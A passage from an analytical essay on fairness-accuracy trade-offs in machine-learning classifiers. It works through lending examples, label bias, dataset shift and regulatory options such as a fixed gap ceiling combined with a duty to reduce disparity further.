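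Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy for the worse-served group by adding synthetic images to the training data. With 10,000 original images, the group's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6%. But the equal opportunity gap widened from 0.23 to 0.25. A limit of 0.24 on the gap would have ruled out the more accurate model and allowed the less accurate one. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the accuracy of the worst-served group when errors are the concern, and collecting more data on that group.

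Harm to both groups seems less common with tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that methods for such data tend to lower the rate of positive decisions for the privileged group and raise it for the other. One exception is Narla's gradient boosting model for Lending Club loans, which originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. Adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, although only 20% of the loans in the data defaulted. If the lender had refused everyone the model flagged, borrowers at every income level would have been worse off. The switch to balanced accuracy is again partly responsible.

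### Poor models and hard datasets

Suppose an auditor visits two banks whose classifiers are both 71% accurate. The bank in Population 1 has a gap of 0.20, and the bank in Population 2 has a gap of 0.46. At that accuracy, the first bank could have reduced its gap to 0.14, but no classifier in the second bank's model class could have a gap smaller than 0.46. Without the curves, the auditor would wrongly blame the second bank for its larger gap, and the first could claim that its own disparity came from the data.

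Researchers have measured disparities that came from how a model was built. Taufiq and colleagues found that a poorly trained COMPAS model had larger fairness violations than a well-trained one at the same accuracy. Narla applied a tool meant to reduce the demographic parity gap to a random forest that predicted students' results, and the gap rose from 0.24 to 0.36. From that result, a developer might have decided that a limit of 0.1 was impossible on this data.

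The problem was that the random forest had memorized its training records, so cut-offs chosen on those records didn't suit new students. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.007. The dataset has only 395 students, so none of these figures is precise, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

Chance in training can also look like bias in the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that most of the unfairness it measured vanished once it accounted for the arbitrariness of individual models' predictions. The paper stresses that reliable violations would still be a concern, but a developer who trains one model and finds a gap can't yet tell whether it would persist if the model were retrained.

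The opposite mistake is to blame training for a disparity that no available model avoids. In one experiment, for example, Wang and colleagues erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and for Black defendants in COMPAS, but always 10% for men and for white defendants. They then filled each blank with the feature's most common value. Both the estimated best accuracy at a given level of fairness and the accuracy of a leading fairness method fell, so an auditor who saw only the method's results could have blamed the method.

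This doesn't necessarily excuse the bank. If it kept poor records on one group, a model could lie on the curve and still be more unfair than it would have been with better records, because the curve only compares models that use the same data. To find out how much better records would help, the bank would have to collect some and estimate the curve again. Wang and colleagues erased the data artificially, so their experiment shows that poor records can have this effect, but not how often they do at real lenders.

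### Moving a limit to another measure

A limit chosen for one measure can be much too loose or too strict for another. For Population 1, the formulas for the best cut-offs give these losses of accuracy:

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with no requirement | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy lost at a limit of 0.10 | 0.45 points | 0.09 points |
| Accuracy lost at a limit of 0 | 1.25 points | 0.56 points |

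By accepting a loss of 0.45 points of accuracy, the bank could reduce its demographic parity gap to 0.10 or its equal opportunity gap to about 0.02. If it switched to equal opportunity but kept the limit at 0.10, it would miss most of the improvement it could get for the same loss.

Goethals and colleagues measured the same kind of difference on real data. The table gives the average loss of precision, in percentage points, from enforcing exact equality at every selection rate from 1% to 100%.

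| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Dutch | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17K (skin conditions) | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Equal opportunity reduced accuracy less than demographic parity did on all six datasets, but no single factor would convert one loss into the other. The loss under demographic parity was nearly eight times as large on CelebA and less than twice as large on COMPAS and Law.

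Equal opportunity can even reduce accuracy more than demographic parity does. When Goethals and colleagues added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features in Adult, the accuracy loss from equal opportunity rose much faster than the loss from demographic parity. Demographic parity only requires selecting enough people from that group, whether or not they are qualified. Equal opportunity requires selecting the same share of qualified people from each group, which is difficult if the model can barely distinguish the disadvantaged group's qualified members from the rest. A regulator that assumed equal opportunity always reduced accuracy less could set a limit that is far too strict for a group with poor-quality records.

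### In defense of a fixed limit

The best argument for a fixed limit is that it is easy to check and hard to bargain over. To check a demographic parity limit, an auditor needs only one model's approval rate for each group. To check a limit based on the curve, the auditor also has to choose a model class, train some of its models well and estimate the uncertainty. A company usually has more data and engineers than its regulator, so it could influence the result. If it proposes a narrow model class or trains its comparison models badly, the estimated curve will be too high and its own model will look better than it is.

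A limit known in advance removes opportunities to bargain and lets a developer plan for it from the start. Meta, by contrast, saw test results before it agreed on its targets, which gave it a chance to bargain. There is no direct comparison of how companies behave under fixed limits and under limits based on a curve, so this argument is only a plausible prediction.

Fixed limits are also convenient for monitoring a model after deployment, because they don't require a new curve every month. Narla designed an alarm that measures the demographic parity gap at regular intervals, adds up any excess over 0.11 (the 0.1 convention plus a small allowance), and goes off when the total passes 0.1. A model with a gap of 0.19 exceeds 0.11 by about 0.08 each time, so it triggers the alarm at the second check. In a simulation, the alarm caught nine of 21 adjusted models within two checks because they had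 never met the convention, and another five after their gaps had started to widen.

Even after a limit is fixed, the parties can still bargain over what to measure. In Narla's COMPAS test set, leaving out the groups with fewer than 30 people removed eight of the 1,235 defendants. That alone reduced the unadjusted gradient boosting model's equalized odds gap from 1.00 to 0.30.

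## Whether fairness requirements should depend on the data

Taufiq and colleagues oppose a uniform limit partly because it can be incompatible with an accuracy floor. But someone could accept that and still say that the limit should stay and the accuracy floor should give way. To conclude that each dataset needs its own requirement, the argument has to go through five premises:

1. Trade-off curves differ between datasets.
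2. The same limit therefore lowers accuracy much more on some datasets than on others.
3. Lost accuracy, as measured on the dataset, is a real loss to people.
4. The dataset represents the population the model will serve.
5. A large enough loss can justify a weaker requirement.

Experiments on real data support the first premise, and Populations 1 and 2 illustrate the second. The other three premises are much easier to dispute.

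### When the labels are wrong

Accuracy measures how often a classifier agrees with the labels. If the labels record past discrimination, a problem called label bias, then agreeing with them less often may be an improvement.

Suppose the bank's file on Population 1 is wrong about group 2. Loan officers recorded late payers as defaulters in group 2 but not in group 1. Each group 2 applicant's true probability of repaying is 0.2 higher than the file implies, so the two groups are identical. The bank has only the file, so it applies its cut-offs to the recorded probabilities.

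| Cut-offs for groups 1 and 2 | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy according to the file | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 71.25% | 68.75% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0 | 68.75% | 71.25% |

Moving to cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 lowers accuracy by 1.25 points according to the file, but actually raises it by 1.25 points. The best possible cut-offs in reality are 0.5 and 0.3, but they would look wasteful on a curve drawn from the file.

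Label bias can also distort the fairness measure. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, the equal opportunity gap is 0.17 among people the file lists as repayers, but 0.25 among those who would truly repay. The demographic parity gap doesn't use labels, so it isn't affected.

Parity improves true accuracy only if the labels are quite wrong. If group 2's true probabilities were only 0.1 higher than the recorded ones, half of the 20-point difference in recorded repayment rates would be real, and cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 would have the same true accuracy as 0.5 and 0.5. With smaller errors in the labels, parity would lower true accuracy, though by less than it lowers accuracy measured against the recorded labels.

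In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated label bias using the COMPAS data. They treated the original labels as correct, generated a second, biased set, and dropped some records so that both groups had the same rate of positive labels. They then trained several classifiers on the biased labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on the correct ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias. When the groups' correct rates of positive labels differed, fairness lowered accuracy when label bias was small and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

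Since Wick and colleagues added the bias themselves, their experiment can't show how biased real labels are. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used real data on 856 pupils, with one set of labels from people's predictions of how the pupils would do at school and another from their actual results. Among models trained on the predictions, the fairer ones were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions did worse on the actual results, so an organization that chose its method from that trade-off curve could choose badly. The dataset is small, and the actual results probably contain some bias too. On large census datasets, which Defrance and colleagues consider free of label bias, performance fell as the limit on unfairness tightened.

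More data won't necessarily fix biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative affected models' fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did. If the bank's loan officers keep mislabeling group 2, adding more of the group's records to the file will add more wrong labels.

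How much this weakens the case for data-specific limits depends on what the labels record. A hiring label often records a manager's opinion, and arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS labels cover only two years and rest on the assumption that no crime goes undetected. Label bias is probably less of a problem in lending, because repayment is an observed event. If the "historical factors" in Taufiq and colleagues' crime example include heavier policing of one group, some of the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement is just agreement with past police decisions.

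### When the labels are right but the features are poor

Fairness can lower accuracy even if every label is correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the trade-off to features that are less informative about the disadvantaged group. In their example, an exam is supposed to separate qualified from unqualified people. Half of each group is qualified, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around these averages:

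| | Unqualified | Qualified | Most accurate cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Disadvantaged group | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap more in the disadvantaged group. With the most accurate cut-offs, the exam rejects 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 removes this difference, but more than twice as many unqualified people in the disadvantaged group now pass (15.9% instead of 6.7%). Accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. (Dutta and colleagues use an approximation to the error rates, and these are the exact figures for their example.)

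This lost accuracy is real, because the additional people who pass are unqualified, but its size depends on what the institution measures. Suppose the institution adds a second test, on which the disadvantaged group's qualified members average 2 and its unqualified members average 1. Equal opportunity then lowers accuracy in that group from 94.3% to 92.7%, a loss of 1.6 points instead of 2.4. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes the group's qualified and unqualified members easier to separate only if it contains information about the label that the existing features lack.

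They also prove that, for a fair rule that looks inaccurate on the given data, there is an "ideal" population in which the same rule is both fair and as accurate as possible. The theorem shows only that such a population can be described mathematically, and usually many can. It gives no reason to think that the actual applicants resemble any of them.

### When the dataset isn't the population

A curve describes the population that the data came from. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) studied how much results change with place, year and the definition of the label. They built new datasets from US census surveys and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, as in the Adult dataset.

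Adjusting cut-offs to reach demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and the gap changed unpredictably. A model that achieved parity in the state where it was trained often didn't achieve it in other states.

This also happens with the two invented populations. Cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 give exact parity in Population 1. If the bank opens a branch in Population 2 and keeps the same cut-offs, it approves two-thirds of group 1 and one-third of group 2, a gap of 0.33.

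Differences between years mattered less. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity gap barely changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. This is somewhat reassuring for a bank that re-estimates its curve every year or two, though the data cover only a few years without a major economic shock.

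The choice of income threshold also changed the results. In 1994, the year of the Adult data, 76% of people had incomes below $50,000, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset with exact incomes and tried other thresholds. For the same people, parity lowered accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. A limit calibrated on Adult therefore depends partly on a round-number threshold chosen in the 1990s.

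These findings support the first two premises, since they are further evidence that one limit can have very different effects. But they also make "the dataset" a slippery basis for a requirement. A national lender could estimate one curve for the country or one for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two options for a gap between white and Black people:

| | One national model | A separate model for each state |
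|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no adjustment | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Gap with no adjustment | 17.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Accuracy after adjusting for parity | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Remaining gap (negative if it favors Black people) | 0.3 points | −0.6 points |

Working state by state was more accurate than working nationally, and both approaches nearly closed the national gap. But a national model can have no overall gap while favoring one group in some states and the other group elsewhere. Unless the regulator specifies the population, a lender can pick whichever one gives it the weakest requirement.

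A training sample can be skewed even when it comes from the right population. In another simulation, Wick and colleagues made positive labels artificially rare among the protected group's training records, although they weren't rare in the population. Two methods that enforced parity on the training records overcorrected and favored the protected group on representative test data. A method that enforced parity on a large, representative set of unlabeled records stayed close to parity. A bank could use this approach for demographic parity, because that requires only applicants' features and groups. But reviewers of the paper noted that unlabeled data without the same skew may be hard to find. A lender's own files are already skewed, since it sees outcomes only for people it approved.

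### Weak limits where groups are most unequal

Even if the labels are right and the data match the population, a large loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily justify a weak requirement. Suppose a bank stops reducing the gap when each further reduction of 0.01 would lower accuracy by more than 0.05 points. This rule allows a gap of 0.50 in Population 2, four times what it allows in Population 1, so it gives the least protection to the applicants who face the largest disparity.

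A data-specific rule can also permit a larger gap when the records are worse. Suppose the bank in Population 1 has detailed records on group 1 but none that help it distinguish between members of group 2. It knows only that 40% of them repay. Its most accurate rule is to refuse everyone in group 2, which gives a gap of 0.63 and an accuracy of 65.6%. The bank can narrow the gap by approving people in group 2 at random, but each approval lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.4. Under the same stopping rule, the bank could keep a gap of 0.56, whereas with good records it would have had to reduce the gap to 0.125.

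The bank has some incentive to improve its records anyway, since with good records and no requirement it would be 71.25% accurate, so it is unlikely to destroy records to get a looser limit. Neglect is a more realistic worry, because a lender that has never served group 2 has little reason to study it, and a requirement based on the lender's current curve would allow the resulting disparity.

The argument is also incomplete, because the curve shows what is achievable but not how much disparity applicants should have to accept. That requires a separate moral argument. If nothing in the model class meets a reasonable standard, it may follow that the bank should use a different model, make the decision differently, or not automate it at all.

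### Cooper and Abrams on the trade-off framing

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that researchers who study this trade-off state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave implicit the moral assumptions they make before drawing a curve. They argue that these moral assumptions can perpetuate the unfairness the research is meant to reduce.

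The first objection is to the language of optimization. A company with a fixed supply of steel can build more cars only by building fewer planes. Describing fairness and accuracy in the same way presents them as rivals and draws attention away from cases where they improve together. Researchers also tend to speak of the "cost of fairness" and hardly ever of the cost of accuracy, which puts the burden of justification on fairness. This complaint about wording is fair, and it is easy to address because the curve can be read in both directions. In Population 2, for example, the proposal sounds much less attractive when described as letting a bank widen its gap from 0.10 to 0.67 to gain 4.8 points of accuracy.

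Next, they object to treating fairness as equality. Most measures in this literature test whether two rates are equal at the moment of decision. Affirmative action is meant to correct for earlier disadvantages, which may require treating groups differently, and a measure of strict equality does not allow for that. If the bank in Population 1 approved group 2 at a higher rate than group 1 to make up for decades of refusals, this would count as a violation of demographic parity. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a fixed limit of 0.10 and to one chosen from a curve.

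Their most serious charge is that if past unfairness shaped the labels, accuracy measures agreement with that unfairness. Trading fairness against accuracy then means trading fairness against unfairness, which they call tautological. They add that giving weight to such a measure favors the status quo and may compound the original injustice. The example of the mislabeled file shows how this can happen. But the charge is too strong in general, because labels can be partly right. Parity still lowered true accuracy when less than half of the recorded difference in repayment was false.

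Cooper and Abrams also criticize the field for ignoring long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who measured how much fairness requirements in pretrial detention would increase violent crime, assumed that policymakers want to maximize immediate benefits. But detaining someone may make a later arrest more likely, and policymakers usually care about such effects. A static curve has the same weakness in lending. Repaying a loan improves a person's credit history, and people the bank refuses don't get that chance. The curve includes only the immediate results of each decision. Re-estimating it later would capture the later effects but wouldn't show that the bank's policy had caused them.

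Finally, they criticize the proposal to collect more data about disadvantaged groups, which some researchers call active fairness. Collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and US authorities have long watched some of these groups especially closely. Their targets have included Martin Luther King and, after the September 11 attacks, Muslims. Disclosure is also riskier for some people than for others. A transgender applicant, for example, may face discrimination after answering a question about gender. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, had already criticized Dutta and colleagues for placing this burden on the disadvantaged group, and thought extra data collection would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but perhaps tolerable in health care.

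Dutta and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that people who apply for jobs or loans want the institution to look at them more closely, much as a job applicant would rather have an interview than a quick rejection, and that an institution can collect the additional features from everyone. Collecting them from everyone answers the complaint about unequal burdens, at least in principle. The suggestion that applicants consent to this is less convincing, since an applicant who badly needs a loan isn't in a good position to refuse a question.

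Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their moral assumptions, vary them, and check whether the conclusions change, as they would with mathematical assumptions. For example, researchers could treat surveillance as a constraint and ask how much of it a gain in fairness would justify, or whether a few well-chosen features would be enough. Cooper and Abrams also say that it may be time to reconsider the trade-off framing. Their case for varying the assumptions is stronger than their case for dropping the framing, because a bank that stops drawing the curve still has to choose cut-offs, which determine who gets loans and how many borrowers default.

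### Replies on behalf of data-specific limits

Defenders of data-specific requirements can argue that the bank in Population 2 didn't create the difference between its two groups. With repayment rates of 70% and 30%, even perfect predictions would leave a demographic parity gap of 0.40. To reduce the gap to 0.10, the bank would have to approve about 1,420 more people in group 2 for every 10,000 applicants, and about 830 of them would default. It would also refuse about 1,420 more people in group 1, of whom about 830 would have repaid. A default can ruin a borrower's credit for years, so group 2 as a whole might not be better off.

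This is a good reason not to insist on parity regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't excuse the bank's whole gap. The most accurate rule has a demographic parity gap of 0.67, well above the 0.40 that perfect predictions would produce. It approves 89% of the people in group 1 who would repay, but only 31% of those in group 2. The bank refuses most of the creditworthy people in group 2 because its features can't distinguish them from those who would default. That part of the disparity comes from how the bank predicts, so someone who thinks demographic parity unfairly blames the bank for social inequality should be even more troubled by the equal opportunity gap of 0.59.

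A steep loss of accuracy can therefore be a reason to improve the data instead of loosening the limit. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, provide the best large-scale evidence that this can work. They studied property taxes using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of US counties. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. Many assessors have little information, so their estimates tend toward the local average. In the extreme case, an assessor who knew only that homes average $200,000 would value both a $100,000 home and a $300,000 home at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper home would then pay three times as much tax per dollar of actual value.

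Smith and colleagues defined unfairness as the tendency of assessments to overtax cheaper homes. Counties with more accurate assessments were also fairer. In simulated assessment models, adding property features usually improved accuracy, and when it did, fairness also improved more than 99% of the time. Adding census data about neighborhoods would significantly improve both in hundreds of counties. Because this data is already public, using it also avoids some of the surveillance that worries Cooper and Abrams. A US lender would have to be more careful, because neighborhood data can be a close proxy for race.

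These results don't rule out a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Current assessments are far from the best achievable, which leaves room to improve both together, and Smith and colleagues say it is an open question whether a trade-off would appear closer to the limit. They studied price predictions and used a fairness measure specific to taxation, so the 99% figure may not apply to decisions to approve or refuse.

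The kind of data matters too. Ding and colleagues compared the 1994 data, which covers about 50,000 people, with a 2018 dataset of 1.6 million. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 in the 2018 data. The comparison is rough, because $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 and the data came from different surveys. Still, more rows of the same kind don't guarantee a smaller gap, which fits the theorem of Dutta and colleagues about features that add new information.

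If better features aren't available, the bank could add options besides approving or refusing a loan. It might offer borderline applicants smaller first loans, so that a default does less damage and a repayment improves the person's record, or it might have a loan officer review their applications. These options don't appear on the curve because every classifier in the model class has to approve or refuse. The bank could also choose not to use the model, but if loan officers with the same prejudices as before take over, applicants in group 2 could end up worse off.

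### A fixed ceiling with a duty to go lower

A regulator can keep a fixed limit and still use the curve. Suppose it adopts two rules:

- No lender may have a demographic parity gap above 0.20, whatever its data.
- Below that ceiling, a lender must keep narrowing the gap as long as each further 0.01 lowers accuracy by no more than 0.05 points.

The table applies them to both populations and to the bank with no useful records on group 2.

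| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 1 with poor records on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with no requirement | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Gap with only the duty to go lower | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gap with only the ceiling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap with both | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy lost with both | 0.31 points | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |

Each rule covers a case that the other handles badly. In Population 1, the ceiling alone would let the bank stop at a gap of 0.20, although reducing it to 0.125 would lose only about another quarter of a point of accuracy. In Population 2, the duty alone would allow a gap of 0.50.

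The ceiling also increases the accuracy a bank loses by neglecting its records. If the bank with poor records faced only the duty to go lower, good records would raise its accuracy from 65.5% to 70.9%, a gain of 5.5 points. With the ceiling as well, its accuracy with poor records is 62%, so the gain from good records is 8.9 points.

However, the duty has an effect only if the ceiling is loose enough or the duty is strong enough. With a ceiling of 0.10 and the same duty, both populations end up at exactly 0.10. Even the bank in Population 1 would then lose 0.06 points of accuracy for the next 0.01, which is more than the duty requires, so the combination is just a fixed standard. If the regulator doubled the accuracy that lenders must be willing to give up, to 0.10 points for each 0.01, Population 1 would go all the way to parity while Population 2 stayed at 0.20.

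Supporters of data-specific limits would still object to the ceiling. For the bank in Population 2, it means about 330 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, and 0.20 is no less arbitrary than 0.10. If that bank needs 70% accuracy to survive, it can't comply, because it would be only 68.4% accurate at the ceiling. The regulator could grant a temporary exemption on the condition that the bank collects better data, but then lenders would lobby for exemptions. If the regulator refuses, the bank may close, and the people in group 2 who were getting loans would lose them too.

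Supporters of fixed limits would object to the duty, because someone has to estimate the curve and the lender is usually best placed to distort it. With the ceiling, a bank in Population 1 that exaggerated its loss of accuracy could keep a gap of at most 0.20, instead of 0.125. Whether the improvement is worth the expense of audits probably depends on how many lenders face a trade-off like Population 1's, which nobody has measured.

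Cooper and Abrams could reply that both rules still define fairness as equal rates and accuracy as agreement with the file. If the file on group 2 is wrong in the way described earlier, the duty stops the bank in Population 1 at a gap of 0.125, even though continuing to parity would make its decisions more accurate in reality. The bank would have to check the labels to discover this, for example by going back to the payment records of borrowers its loan officers marked as defaulters, because the curve wouldn't reveal it.
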